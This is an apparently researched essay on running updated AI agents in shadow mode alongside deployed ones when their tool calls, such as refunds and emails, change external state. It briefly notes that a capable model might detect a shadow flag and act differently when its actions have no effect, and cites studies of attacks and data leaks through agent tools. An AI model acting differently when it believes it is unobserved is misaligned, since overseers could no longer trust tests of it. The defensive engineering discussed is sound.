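# Shadow-mode updating of AI agents whose actions have side effects

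## Running an old and a new version side by side

Shadow mode is a way to test a software update on live work without letting the update affect that work. The old version keeps doing the work while the new version runs on the same inputs and writes its output to a log. The operator compares the log with what the old version did and, if the two agree for long enough, lets the new version take over.

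The method suits programs that respond to requests, such as a web shop, because the operator can discard a response that nobody has received. It is harder to apply to AI agents, which also send messages, move money and edit records, and whose next actions depend on the results. If nobody carries out the new version's actions, it is unclear what the operator is comparing, a problem that rarely arises with web pages.

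### An agent that issues refunds

An agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action and receives the result until it has finished the task. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents, in which the model picks each step as it goes, from workflows, in which the developer fixes the order of the steps beforehand. The paper comes from Nubank, a bank with more than 100 million users, where agents answer customers' questions about late cards, credit limits and overdue loans.

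An agent acts through tool calls. The developer gives the model a list of tools, which are functions, each with a name, a description and arguments. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model outputs a structured request with a tool's name and arguments, and the developer's application, never the model, runs the function. The application then sends the result to the model in the next request, along with everything that came before. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same round trip, which repeats for as many calls as the task needs. One of the tools it suggests issues refunds for lost orders.

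Picture, then, an online shop whose customer-service agent has three tools: one looks up an order, one issues a refund and one emails the customer. A customer writes that her headphones never came. The agent might work through the case like this:

1. It calls the lookup tool with the order number. The result says that the order was for headphones at 80 euros and that the carrier has marked the parcel as lost.
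2. It calls the refund tool with the order number and the amount. The result is a confirmation number.
3. It calls the email tool with the customer's address and a short message that quotes the confirmation number. The result is the word "sent".
4. It writes a closing reply in the chat and stops.

The refund took eighty euros out of the shop's account, and the email put a message in the customer's inbox. The account, the inbox and the order database are external state, meaning anything outside the model and its conversation that an action can change. A change to external state is a side effect of the call, separate from the value the call returns.

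A tool's side effect is easy to tell apart in code from the text it returns to the model. *τ-bench* (2024) is a benchmark that tests agents in a simulated shop and a simulated airline. Its function for exchanging an item checks that the order has arrived and that the replacement is available. It then writes the status "exchange requested" into the order record, which is the side effect, and returns the record as text, which is all the model sees of the change.

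A version's history is the inputs, actions and results available to it when it chooses its next action. In the example, the email in step 3 can quote a confirmation number only because step 2 added one to the history. The trajectory is the whole sequence of actions and results, from the complaint to the closing reply.

Agents of this kind are already on the market. PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026) reports their launch in Amazon Connect Customer, Amazon Web Services' customer-service suite. Nubank's agent for undelivered cards has two tools that read data and one, `reissue_card`, that sends a new card to the same address or a different one.

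### Why the agent has to change

An update to such an agent can be a new model, a reworded instruction or an altered tool. The shop can put off some updates, but it has to change models when the company running its current one retires it. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model. On 30 September 2026 it announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and on 30 November it shut the model off. Requests for that model now return an error. Claude Opus 4.5 follows on 22 January 2027. A shop whose agent runs on one of these models gets about two months to find out how the replacement behaves.

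The replacement may well behave differently, even if it is the better model. When Gupta and colleagues moved their card agent from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, it began answering customers without first calling the tools that fetch their data. GPT-5 called them only when explicitly instructed to, whereas GPT-4.1 had inferred from context that it should. Adding one line to the prompt fixed this. The GPT-5 version then failed less often than the old one on every offline check except conciseness, and it also did better with real customers. The shop's equivalent would be an agent that tells a customer about her parcel without looking up the order. General benchmarks of the new model would not have revealed this fault, because it lay in how this model interpreted these instructions.

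Nubank released each variant to 1% of traffic and increased that share if the variant did well. Engineers call this a canary release. It works, but the customers in that 1% are dealing with a version that has never handled a live case. Shadow mode is meant to test the updated version on live cases without exposing customers to it. The team leaves the deployed version, the incumbent, to handle each case. It runs the updated version, the candidate, on the same inputs, but only records its outputs and compares them with the incumbent's. If the team is satisfied with the results, it puts the candidate in charge, a step called promotion.

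### A proxy in front of two web applications

Groš, Kovačević and colleagues (2021), in *Controlled Update of Software Components*, built a system for ordinary software that runs the unpatched and patched versions of an application concurrently and leaves the unpatched one in full control. It is meant for security patches that users are afraid to install, either because the application is critical or because the vendor guarantees correct operation only in one exact configuration.

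Between the clients and the two versions sits a proxy, a program through which all the traffic passes. For each request from a client, the proxy goes through four steps:

1. It forwards the request to the unpatched version, the incumbent.
2. It makes a copy, adjusts it, and sends it to the patched version, the candidate.
3. It returns the incumbent's response to the client. The candidate's response goes no further than the proxy.
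4. It compares the two responses, ignores the differences it has instructions to expect, and raises an alarm at any other.

The proxy compares responses in batches because one version may answer much later than the other. It attaches a key to each request and its copy, collects the responses as they arrive, and compares the matched pairs at an interval the operator sets. The client may therefore already have the old version's answer by the time a comparison triggers an alarm.

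Much of the work is in the adjustment in step 2. Web applications protect their forms with tokens. The server puts a secret random value in a page and checks that the client's next request returns it. Each version generates its own values, but the client receives only the incumbent's. An unmodified copy of the client's next request would therefore contain a token that the candidate never issued. To prevent this, the proxy stores the token from the candidate's last response and puts it in the copy in place of the incumbent's. Cookies need similar handling because each version sets its own.

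Item identifiers also have to be translated between the two versions. Each version has its own database, and the same headphones can be item 12 in the old version and item 57 in the candidate. When a customer adds item 12 to her cart, item 57 must therefore be added to the candidate's cart. When she pays, the candidate also processes a purchase, but it records that purchase in its own database, which no customer depends on. This separation will matter for agents.

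The proxy also needs a way to separate differences that matter from noise. Groš and colleagues gave it a learning mode for this, in which the operator runs two copies of the same unpatched version and logs every difference between them. Because the code is identical, this same-version comparison captures only noise, such as tokens, session data, or timestamps that disagree because the copied request arrives slightly later. The operator uses the log to write a short configuration file that lists the differences to ignore and the values to swap. The proxy applies this file once the patched version replaces one of the two copies.

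They tried the proxy on three applications, and each of them brought a new complication:

- eShopOnWeb is a sample web shop from Microsoft in which users log in, fill a cart and buy things. It returns plain HTML pages, and its configuration file needed only two entries, the token and the item identifiers.
- Odoo is business software for accounting, stock and sales. It mostly sends structured data in the JSON format, where the same object can list its attributes in any order. Comparing such data as text raised false alarms, so the proxy compares the objects attribute by attribute, down through every nested level.
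- OpenProject is a project-management tool whose users upload files. Its requests come in several parts, and the proxy needed extra code to take them apart and put them together again.

Some of the fixes were rough. To match HTML tags that list the same attributes in a different order, the proxy extracts the letters from each tag, sorts them alphabetically, and treats the tags as equal if the results match. It would therefore also accept "eman" for "name", a risk the researchers consider negligible.

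Parallel running worked, but the reported runs paired an application with itself. For Odoo, the log showed only expected differences between two instances of the same version. These runs show that one stream of requests can drive two copies of a real application and that an operator can filter the noise out of the comparison, neither of which was obvious beforehand. They don't show that the proxy catches a faulty patch, because they included no patch. Odoo's configuration file also exempts anything labelled `date` or `id` from the comparison, so a patch that got a date wrong would probably go undetected.

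Groš and colleagues say the method works best for patches that only fix bugs. Even a bug fix shows up as a difference between the versions, which leaves open whose response the client should get, and a new function has no counterpart in the old version to compare it with. All three applications also use HTTP, which gives each request one response, so the two versions move in lockstep. Under a looser protocol, one version might send message A and then message B while the other sends B and then A, to the same effect, and somebody would have to write a proxy that recognises the two orders as equivalent. The randomness in tokens and cookies is also easier to handle because their place in the page is known. The researchers expect more trouble from operating-system scheduling, inaccurate timers and data from sources other than the user, which they leave to later research.

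In regression testing, developers run a fixed collection of tests on the old and new versions. In differential testing, they feed machine-generated inputs to separate programs that should do the same job. Shadow mode adds to these tests by using what real users do over days or weeks, so it can reach cases that no test author imagined. However, it covers only what those users do while it runs.

### The proposal for industrial control systems

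The same paper extends the idea to software that acts on the physical world. A SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system lets people monitor and control industrial equipment by collecting and displaying measurements and sending commands to the machines' controllers. Groš and colleagues propose running a patched SCADA system on a second, otherwise identical computer alongside the unpatched one.

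Such a system communicates with both the equipment and a human operator, so the proposal puts a proxy on each side. The proxy on the equipment side lets the unpatched system's commands through and blocks the patched system's commands, using them only to check whether both systems sent the same commands to the same devices. The proxy on the operator side repeats every click and cursor movement on the patched system and compares the two displays as images. The operator sees only the unpatched system's display.

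The researchers hope the method will work better with control traffic than on the web, because control traffic is more regular and has fewer possible inputs and states. They have not tested this or built a prototype, and they present the proposal as a sketch of future work.

This is still the more relevant part of the paper for agents. A command to open a valve is much more like a refund than a web page is, because its whole purpose is to change something elsewhere. The proposal is to record such a command without sending it, and a shop that wanted to run its refund agent in shadow mode would probably think of doing the same.

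### Shadow evaluation of language models today

For language models that only return text, shadow evaluation has become an ordinary product feature. AWS's *Shadow tests* describes it for SageMaker, Amazon's model-hosting service, which copies live requests to the new variant but returns only the production variant's responses to the application. The customer can discard the new variant's responses or log them for comparison. Together AI's *Shadow experiments* describes a platform that sends a copy of each sampled request to a shadow deployment, measures its performance, and discards its answer. Operators can mirror a random fraction of requests or select by user, so that each user is either always or never in the sample. If the candidate performs well, they promote it through a rollout that shifts live traffic in steps. LiteLLM's *A/B Testing* calls the candidate a "silent model" and runs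 it in the background so that the user never waits for it.

Cost, speed and error rates are easy to compare this way. Agreement between answers is harder to check, because two good answers to the same question seldom share their wording, and an attribute-by-attribute check like Odoo's has nothing to compare. Ramp's *Shadow models* mirrors requests to up to three models and compares cost and latency, but lists its agreement check as "coming soon". LiteLLM's *Evaluate on Your Traffic* uses another language model as a judge. The judge sees the two answers labeled A and B, with no indication of which one the user got, and picks one or declares a tie.

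Lo's *Shadow Evaluations* reports a result from LiteLLM's own traffic. The candidate was a router, a program that sends each request to one of several models and mostly picks a cheaper one. It matched or beat the current model on 88.1% of 143 judged responses, and the judging cost $1.55. With that sample size, sampling error alone is about five percentage points either way. Comparing two answers also doesn't show whether either was good, so LiteLLM has since added optional grades from 1 to 5, which it warns are also only the judge's estimates.

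These services compare two responses to the same request. The design has spread to agents, described in nearly the same words. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists shadow mode among the ways to evaluate agents in production. The new agent runs in parallel with the production agent, their outputs are compared, and users receive only the production agent's output.

### Five premises

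That advice rests on an analogy with web applications. A web application turns inputs into outputs, and an operator can check a new version by comparing its outputs with the old version's. An agent also turns inputs into outputs, so a clean shadow run should justify promoting the shop's new refund agent. This argument needs five premises, and each has a counterpart in the system that Groš and colleagues built or in their case for it.

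1. Discarding the candidate's output cancels its whole effect. The proxy holds on to the patched version's response, and the client never learns that there was one. For the shop, the premise says that if the candidate's refund request ends up only in a log, then the customer, the bank account and the order database are just as they would have been without the candidate.

2. The candidate keeps receiving the inputs it would receive if it were in charge. The proxy sends every client request to both versions, with tokens and identifiers swapped so that the copy makes sense to the patched one. The refund candidate would likewise have to see the complaint, the order details, the confirmation number and the customer's next message as it would see them if it were handling the case alone.

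3. The operator can tell meaningful differences from noise. Learning mode does this for tokens and timestamps. The shop needs a way to recognise that two emails with different wording come to the same thing, and that a refund of 80 euros and a refund of 8 euros do not.

4. Learning of a difference after the incumbent has acted is early enough. The proxy compares responses in batches, on the operator's schedule, and does not hold back the incumbent's answer until the comparison is in. In the shop, the alarm could come when the incumbent's refund has already gone out.

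5. A long clean run justifies promotion. Groš and colleagues reason that the longer the two versions run without an unexpected difference, and the more clients use them, the more probable it is that the patch changed nothing, and they sketch a formula for how long is long enough. The shop would count the cases in which incumbent and candidate agreed, and at some number it would let the candidate issue refunds itself.

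## Which tool calls have side effects, and which can be discarded

If the operator only logs the candidate's request for an 80-euro refund and never runs it, the first premise holds. But the candidate then gets no confirmation number to quote in its email, so the operator has a reason to run as many of the candidate's calls as possible and discard everything at the end. That works for the order lookup but not for the refund, because the customer keeps the money even if the operator discards the confirmation number.

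### Two kinds of side effect

*Cordon* (2026), a system that lets an agent's calls take effect as a group or not at all, divides side effects into two kinds. A mutation is a local change, such as an edited file, that the system can roll back. An effect, such as a message or a request to another company's service, makes information or behaviour visible outside the system.

A single tool call can change both records the operator controls and records it doesn't. For example, a shop's refund tool might write "refunded" into the order record and instruct a payment provider to move 80 euros. The operator can restore the order record, but it can't change the provider's records.

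### Safe and idempotent requests

HTTP, the protocol that browsers and web servers use, has long had terms for the side effects of requests. Every request names a method, such as GET to fetch a page or POST to submit a form. MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)*, from Mozilla's reference for web developers, calls a method safe if it doesn't alter the state of the server. GET is safe, so browsers can load pages in advance. According to MDN's *Idempotent*, a method is idempotent if several identical requests have the same intended effect as one. DELETE is idempotent but not safe, since the first request removes the record and repeating it has no further effect on the record. POST isn't guaranteed to be either, so three identical requests to add a row can add three rows.

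The definitions concern what the client asks for, so GET still counts as safe even if the server logs every request. Roy Fielding, one of HTTP's designers, wrote on a web standards mailing list in 2002 that HTTP requires the meaning of a GET to be safe, not its results, and that if a GET costs somebody money, the implementation is at fault. Larry Masinter added that safety ultimately depends on the server rather than the method. This assigns responsibility for side effects, but the operator of a shadow run needs to know whether a call will have them.

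The HTTP method can also make a harmless request look risky. Clients often send a search with many conditions by POST, which doesn't show that the request only reads data. The IETF, which standardises internet protocols, has defined a QUERY method for such requests and labels it safe and idempotent.

Idempotence gives shadow mode only limited protection. It covers identical requests, and a candidate is tested because its requests may differ from the incumbent's. If both versions set an order's status to "refunded", the second write does no harm, but if the candidate sets it to "rejected" and writes last, the live record is wrong. Even an identical request can interfere. The first DELETE usually returns a success code and the next one "not found", so the incumbent gets the error if the candidate's request arrives first.

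### Actions that a system cannot take back

Databases group actions into transactions, which either happen completely or leave no trace. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) divides actions into three kinds, according to whether they must and can be undone when a transaction fails halfway. Some actions, such as writing to a temporary file, don't need to be undone. A protected action, such as an ordinary database update, can and must be undone, usually from a log of old values. A real action, such as operating a cash dispenser or an airplane wing, cannot be undone.

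A system has to hold back a real action until the transaction commits and its effects become final. After that, only a further transaction can correct a mistake, as when an employer pays an underpaid worker the difference. A call is compensable if a later correction can produce an acceptable state, not necessarily the original one. *AtomicFaaS* (2026), which automates such corrections for cloud programs, lists a refund as an operation that neutralises a payment. Undoing a refund is harder for the shop, since it would have to get 80 euros back from a customer who has already received them.

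The same limit appears in systems that save their state at intervals and restart from the last save after a crash. Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues (2002), in *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, point out that a printer can't take back a character and a cash machine can't recover money it has dispensed. They model everything outside the system as one process that cannot roll back. Before the system sends output to that process, it must be able to recover the state from which it sends the output, whatever fails later. Otherwise a bank's computer might restart with no record of a withdrawal after the customer has taken the cash. Meeting this requirement is called the output commit problem.

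*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the agent's epistemic state, meaning its context and accumulated information, from the state of the world. The operator can always roll back the epistemic state by truncating the conversation, so discarding a shadow run restores it. The paper sorts actions into idempotent, reversible, compensable and irreversible, but it uses "idempotent" for actions that change nothing, which are called "safe" in HTTP. HTTP's idempotent methods include deletion, so a team that combines labels from two systems should check whether "idempotent" has the same meaning in both.

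### Who owns the state that changes

Web applications, like agents, write data all the time, including the ones that Groš and colleagues tested. Processing every order twice did no damage in their tests only because each version had its own database. If the sample web shop had charged real cards, the patched version would have charged the customer a second time, and the proxy would have detected no difference because the two confirmation pages matched.

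The earlier *Production-Driven Patch Generation and Validation* (2016) tests automatically generated patches on copies of live traffic and protects the production database by giving the shadow application a read-only connection. The shadow application can't corrupt live data, but presumably it also can't complete requests that need to write to that database.

Both designs confine changes to state that the operator controls, and whether an agent's tool call can be undone likewise depends on who controls the state it changes. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) defines a side effect as reversible if the runtime, the software that runs the agent, can restore the earlier state from a recent snapshot without anyone else's help. Deleting a file is therefore reversible if the file was on the runtime's own disk and the runtime kept a copy, but not if it was in a remote store that the runtime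 doesn't control.

Control over a system isn't quite enough to guarantee that a change to it can be undone. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state, the authority to write it back, and no outside party who has seen or acted on the change. A shop that lists headphones at 8 euros by mistake can correct its page in a minute, but some customers may already have ordered.

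A shadow run can discard a call if the operator can isolate or restore everything the call changes, and if no other person or system, including the incumbent, has relied on the change in the meantime. The shop's order database can meet these conditions, but the payment provider's records and the customer's inbox can't.

### Existing practice runs only the reads

Software teams were separating operations with side effects from those without before there were agents to test. GitHub's *Scientist* announces a library that tests single pieces of code the way the proxy tests whole applications. GitHub built it while rewriting the code that decides who may access a repository, which can run twice without changing anything. The announcement calls it "dangerous and incorrect" to use the library on new code that writes to the same database as the old code or invalidates a cache. GitHub uses the library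 only on read operations.

The library's README, in Debian's copy, adds that the settings determine each time whether the candidate runs, so a candidate responsible for saving data would sometimes fail to save it. The README recommends making every write to both the old and new systems and comparing them when something reads the data. The shop could do this with its order records but not with refunds, because the second refund would go to the same customer.

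For whole services, the technique is called a parallel run. sysdesign-wiki's *Non-idempotent endpoint parallel-run constraint* describes its limit, drawing on a 2021 account by the online retailer Zalando. If the old service records a refund and announces it to other systems, the new service does both again when it receives the same request, and may also send an email. Both return success and identical text, so comparing their responses doesn't reveal the duplicated side effects. The wiki considers idempotent writes safe to run in parallel, but this is true only if both services make the same write. For other writes it suggests, among other options, disconnecting the component that writes and comparing what the new service would have written with what the old one wrote.

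### Eleven tool calls

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) grades twelve classes of agent action by how hard they are to undo. Drafts are fully reversible, blocking a card is partially reversible, and releasing a wire transfer is irreversible. The table below applies the same idea to calls that a shop's or bank's agent might make, and also lists who controls the state each call changes.

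| Call | What changes | Who controls it | Type | Can a shadow run carry it out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | At most a log entry | Shop | Safe | Yes |
| Track a parcel | The shop's remaining lookups | Carrier | Safe, but uses a shared limit | Yes, with its own limit |
| Open a message in the support inbox | The "seen" mark | Shop, shared with the incumbent | Read with a side effect | Only if the mark stays off |
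| Search the web for a customer's name | The search company's records | Search company | Safe in HTTP's sense, irreversible as a disclosure | No |
| Draft an email for a colleague | A saved draft | Shop | Reversible | Yes, if the colleague never sees it |
| Set an order to "refunded" | The order record | Shop | Idempotent and reversible | Only on a copy |
| Block a bank card | The card's status | Bank | Partially reversible, since payments may fail meanwhile | No |
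| Charge 80 euros | Two account balances | Payment provider | Compensable by a refund | No |
| Refund 80 euros | Two account balances | Payment provider | Compensable only if the customer pays again | No |
| Email the customer | Her inbox | Customer | Irreversible | No |
| Delete a file from a partner's store | The partner's files | Partner | Idempotent and irreversible | No |

The verdicts assume that the calls go to the real services. A bank testing its own agent, for instance, could run the card block on a copy of its card system, because the bank owns that system's state.

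### Four hard cases

Opening a message is harmless in itself, but it has a side effect if the mail system then marks the message as seen, because both versions of the agent use that state. Suppose both versions check the support inbox for unread mail, and the candidate opens a customer's reply first. When the incumbent checks, it finds no unread mail, so the customer waits. The log shows a disagreement in which the incumbent appears to have missed a message.

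**A search can disclose information.** The candidate might check an address by typing the customer's name and street into a search engine, even though the incumbent never does this. The operator can discard the results, but the search company still has the query. Waghmare and Sufi test a rule for such leaks. Once an agent has read data, any call that could carry information out needs approval unless its destination is on an approved list. They replayed recorded runs of an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, including 29 in which an attack succeeded and they could identify the action responsible. The rule would have stopped that action for approval in all 29 runs, whereas a simple division into reads and writes would have caught 18. The other 11 were caught because the rule treats web retrieval as a possible leak. In the harmless runs, the rule added only nine approval requests to 1,895. The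 study looked at attacks on agents rather than shadow runs, but a shadow run that lets every read through would also miss leaks through web retrieval.

**A lookup can have side effects if it counts against a shared limit.** Suppose the carrier allows the shop 100 tracking lookups a minute, and the incumbent and the candidate each need 60. Together they exceed the limit, so the carrier refuses some requests from each, and the incumbent starts telling customers that it can't find their parcels. The candidate has caused this without writing anything, and the incumbent it is being compared with now performs worse than it would alone. A separate allowance for the candidate fixes this, if the carrier offers one.

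If both versions call the real refund tool, the customer is refunded twice and gets 160 euros. The usual protection against duplicates is an idempotency key, a label that the client attaches to a request so that the server can recognise a repeat. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2023) proposes a standard way to send one with methods such as POST. Gray's system numbered its deferred actions for much the same reason. The shop could put the incumbent's key on the candidate's request, and a server that supports such keys would then refund the customer only once.

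But the server acts on whichever request comes first. If the candidate asks for 8 euros and its request arrives before the incumbent's, the customer receives 8 euros, and the candidate is no longer in shadow mode. Some services also ignore the key. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) tests how agents come to repeat side effects, and according to one of its tool descriptions, only Mastodon, a social network, honours the key. Keys protect well against an agent that retries its own request, but they don't make it safe to let two agents with different judgement issue the same refund.

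### Who labels the tools

Sorting tool calls this way assumes that the operator knows what each tool does, and a tool's description may not be a reliable guide. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `write_file`, a tool described only as writing content to a file, though its code also sends usage statistics over the network. The researchers added the network code themselves to imitate a recent leak in the agent software OpenClaw. In a shadow run on a copied folder, the file would stay in the copy, but the statistics would still be sent.

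Many agents connect to tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Tool developers can attach hints such as "read-only" or "destructive", but under the specification, clients should not trust these hints unless they trust the source. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools on 20 MCP servers in their own registry. They put 62% of the tools in R0, the lowest of five classes, which covers reads, and 21% in R4, the highest, which includes any delivery of content to outsiders. If those labels are right, a shadow run could carry out calls to most of these tools, subject to the hard cases above.

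The registry's labels may be wrong. The researchers could compare 481 tools with their developers' hints, which implied a different class for 118 of them, stricter in 85 cases and more lenient in 33. The registry is a draft made with AI assistance. When one of its two authors reviewed a sample, again with AI suggestions, only 75 of his 148 ratings matched the registry, and 67 were stricter. Some of the disagreement was over definitions, such as whether a change that also notifies other people is still reversible. For other tools, the right label depends on the call's arguments. A database query that begins with SELECT normally only reads, but it can invoke a function that writes. The AI reviewer rated a browser tool for finding text as a read and overlooked its option to save the output to a file.

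Labelling a write as a read is much worse than labelling a read as a write, because it may give a customer a second refund, while the opposite mistake deprives the candidate of information and makes the comparison less reliable. It therefore makes sense to assume the worst of an unfamiliar tool, and Waghmare and Sufi's classifier puts any call it doesn't recognise in R4. *L3M* (2026), a runtime for agents that extend themselves, computes a tool's risk tier from the kinds of effect the tool may have. A developer can declare a tool harder to undo than its computed tier implies, but not easier, and the system won't start if any declaration breaks this rule. AtomicFaaS keeps one catalog for all the customers of a cloud platform, so somebody has to describe a payment service's refund call only once.

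Adam and colleagues derive the labels from the code. Their analyser traces which inputs can reach a file or the network, and a policy then allows or forbids each type of effect. The analyser can't determine in advance which file a particular call will name, so the tool's developer also wraps each effect in a small check that runs with the call. When the researchers replayed three scenarios, each with a legitimate and a harmful variant, only the combination of analysis and checks allowed every legitimate variant and blocked every harmful one. The analysis alone also blocked every harmful variant, but it rejected a legitimate file edit because it couldn't determine where the tool would write. Three scenarios are a small sample, but they show why a policy needs both the analysis and the checks.

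The more serious limit for the refund agent is that the analysis covers only the tool's own code. When a tool calls a web service, the prototype can restrict which domains it contacts but not what it does there, so it can't distinguish reading a post from publishing one on the same site. Checking a payment and refunding it would usually go to the same provider's domain too, so the shop would still have to label those two calls by hand.

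## What the candidate sees when its call is not carried out

If the operator logs the candidate's refund request without running it, something else has to take the place of the confirmation number in the candidate's history. The second premise depends on this substitute result, because the inputs the candidate would receive if it were in charge include the results of its own calls.

The simplest reply to the candidate's call is a fixed placeholder, such as "ok". If the incumbent has made the same call, the operator can pass on its result. If the call only reads data, the operator can let it run on the live system. Otherwise, a second model can write a plausible reply, or the operator can run the call on a private copy of the shop's systems.

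### Fixed placeholders

Katta adopted shadow runs after an agent sent 140 emails in 12 minutes because a loop failed to stop. In *agent-shadow-mode*, Katta describes a small library that, in shadow mode, logs each tool call instead of running it. The library returns a short placeholder record to the agent with the tool's name, its arguments and the entry `shadow: True`.

In the refund case, this fails at the first step. The candidate looks up the order and gets back only the order number it sent, without the price or any mention of a lost parcel, so whatever it does next is little evidence of what it would do with a real order. Katta warns that an agent whose decisions depend on tool results won't make the same decisions in shadow mode. The library described in the post blocks every tool, but Katta plans a version that runs read-only tools.

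Suppose the lookup did run, and only the refund got a placeholder. The candidate has to write an email without a confirmation number. It might leave the number out, invent one, request the refund again or tell the customer that something went wrong. The incumbent has a real number and does none of this, so the log shows a difference that the test itself caused. A capable model might also work out from the `shadow` entry that its actions have no effect, and might then act differently.

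Developers can replace the library's placeholder with their own, such as a made-up confirmation number. The candidate then gets as far as the email, but its refunds always appear to succeed. A real payment provider sometimes refuses a refund, for instance because somebody has already refunded the order, and the shadow run never tests how the candidate handles a refusal.

Placeholders do little harm when no later step depends on them. The email tool, for example, returns only the word "sent", and the case is nearly over by then. A placeholder would probably also have exposed Katta's loop, because 140 emails in a log are easy to notice.

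### Passing on the old version's results

Multi-version execution runs several versions of an ordinary program on the same inputs and compares their system calls, which are requests to the operating system to read a file, send data and so on. These are roughly equivalent to an agent's tool calls. Only one version really acts, but the others still need replies, so they receive the replies to that version's calls.

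*VARAN the Unbelievable* (Hosek and Cadar, 2015) describes Varan, a system that runs one version of a program as the leader and the others as followers. When the leader writes data, Varan performs the call and records the result in shared memory. When a follower makes the matching call, Varan returns the recorded result without performing the call.

Pina, Andronidis and colleagues, in *Mvedsua* (2019), use Varan to update servers without stopping them. An update goes through these steps:

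1. The old version runs alone and serves clients.
2. When an update arrives, Mvedsua copies the running process, including its memory, and installs the update in the copy. The original becomes the leader and keeps serving clients, and the copy becomes the follower.
3. Mvedsua records the leader's system calls and their results in a ring buffer, a queue of fixed size.
4. The updated follower works through the queue. Each time it makes a system call, Mvedsua compares the call and its arguments with the next entry. If they match, the follower gets the recorded result, and its own call never reaches the operating system.
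5. If they don't match, Mvedsua looks for a rewrite rule, which a programmer has written for a difference that the update should cause. If no rule fits, Mvedsua terminates the follower, and the old version carries on.
6. Once the operator trusts the new version, the two swap roles. The new version serves clients, and the old one follows and can take over again if the new one crashes. Eventually the operator terminates the old version.

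The queue lets the leader run ahead while the follower installs the update, but the leader has to wait if the queue fills up. Pina and colleagues tested this on Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory, with a million entries loaded. When the queue had room for 1,024 calls, the longest wait for a client averaged 7.1 seconds, longer than the 5.0 seconds for an update without a follower. Enlarging the queue to about 17 million calls cut this to 0.12 seconds, close to the 0.10 seconds with no update. An agent makes far fewer calls. The refund case produces three results, which the shop could easily keep until the candidate gets to them.

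Pina and colleagues needed only 11 rewrite rules for 13 successive updates of Vsftpd, a file server, and six of the updates needed none. The rule language comes from *A DSL Approach to Reconcile Equivalent Divergent Program Executions* (Pina, Grumberg and colleagues, 2017), which used 7 rules to run pairs of Redis releases up to 730 code changes apart. A rule can accept calls in a different order, let the follower make a harmless call itself, or alter the recorded result. For example, one Redis release sends slightly longer messages than another, so the recorded result, the leader's count of bytes sent, is wrong for the follower. A rule replaces it with the correct count.

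Mvedsua reduces a server's throughput by 3–9% in normal operation, when one version is running, and by 25–52% when both are. Mx, an earlier system that makes both versions wait for each other at every system call, slowed Redis by a factor of 3 to 16. *sMVX* (Yeoh, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reduces the overhead by duplicating only selected parts of a program.

In one test of Mvedsua, the update introduced a real Redis bug that crashes the server when a client uses a certain command on the wrong type of data. Only the follower crashed, and clients were unaffected. A faulty refund agent is less likely to crash than to make a valid request for the wrong amount. Mvedsua compares arguments, so it would catch this error too, but only if the incumbent's amount is right.

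### Why new features have to wait

Updates often add features, and multi-version execution has to suppress them while the old version leads. Pina and colleagues explain this with a small database in which clients store a value with the command PUT and retrieve it with GET. An update adds PUT-number, which also stores the value's type. Suppose a client uses the new command to store a balance of 1001. The old version rejects the command but the new one stores the balance, so a later GET returns an error from the old version and 1001 from the new one.

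The two versions' data now differ, though neither version has a bug, and any later answer that depends on the balance will differ too. A rule prevents this by replacing the new command with an invalid one before it reaches the follower, so both versions reject the command they receive.

The shadow phase tests only what the two versions have in common. New features get their first live test after the swap, when the old version may not be able to match the new one's behavior. At the first PUT-number command, the old version diverges from the new leader and Mvedsua terminates it, so the operator can no longer fall back to it. Vsftpd avoided this by luck when an update added a command for storing a file, because both versions used the same disk and the old version could find a file it hadn't stored itself.

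Suppose the shop's update adds a tool that orders replacement headphones. The incumbent doesn't have this tool, so it can't supply a result when the candidate calls it. If the shop followed Mvedsua's example, it would hide the tool from the candidate, and the shadow run couldn't test what the update added. A new model is even harder to handle this way, because its improvements are in the choices it makes, and the shop can't write a rule that makes it choose like the old one.

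### Which differences count against an update

Mvedsua's rules describe particular differences. *Tachyon* (Maurer and Brumley, 2012) proposes a more general criterion, under which a patch is safe if it changes the program's behavior only on attack inputs. This suits security patches, which are meant to change only how a program responds to an attack.

A difference in behaviour between the old and patched versions can mean that the patch is faulty, that the old version mishandled an attack, or that both versions are right in different ways. Kravets and Tsafrir, in *Feasibility of Mutable Replay for Automated Regression Testing of Security Updates* (2012), have no automatic way to tell a faulty patch from an attack, but they think an alert is valuable in either case. They consider it harder to recognise that both versions are right. They read the code of 220 Debian security updates and judged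 that a suitable system could tolerate the differences caused by 75% of them. They judged that another 4% changed the program too much, and they couldn't assess the rest. These figures are estimates because Kravets and Tsafrir didn't run the updated programs.

A new model in the refund agent would fail Tachyon's criterion on the first ordinary customer, because it would word the email differently. If it refused a refund that the incumbent granted, someone would have to read the case to find out which version was right.

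When a program reaches code that a patch has changed, the design in *Band-aid Patching*, by Sidiroglou, Ioannidis and Keromytis, runs the old and new versions separately, each with its own view of the file system, and then chooses one to continue with. One policy treats the old code's behaviour as correct and any departure from it as suspect. Another checks the results against known constraints, such as the permitted range of a database field. The early prototype only tries the patched code and goes back to the old code if the patched code fails.

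Constraints would be useful for agents because applying them doesn't require assuming that the incumbent is right. The shop could reject any refund larger than the price of the order, whichever version requests it. But to choose between two refunds after they were requested, it would have to delay both.

### Reusing results in the refund case

In the shop, the incumbent would be the leader. Its calls go to the real systems, and the application logs each call with its arguments and result. The candidate follows, because it can't receive a result until the incumbent's call has returned one. When it looks up the same order, it receives the logged record. When it requests a refund of 80 euros, it receives the incumbent's confirmation number, which it can quote in its email. Apart from that number, the candidate has seen what it would have seen in charge, and the customer has received only one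 refund.

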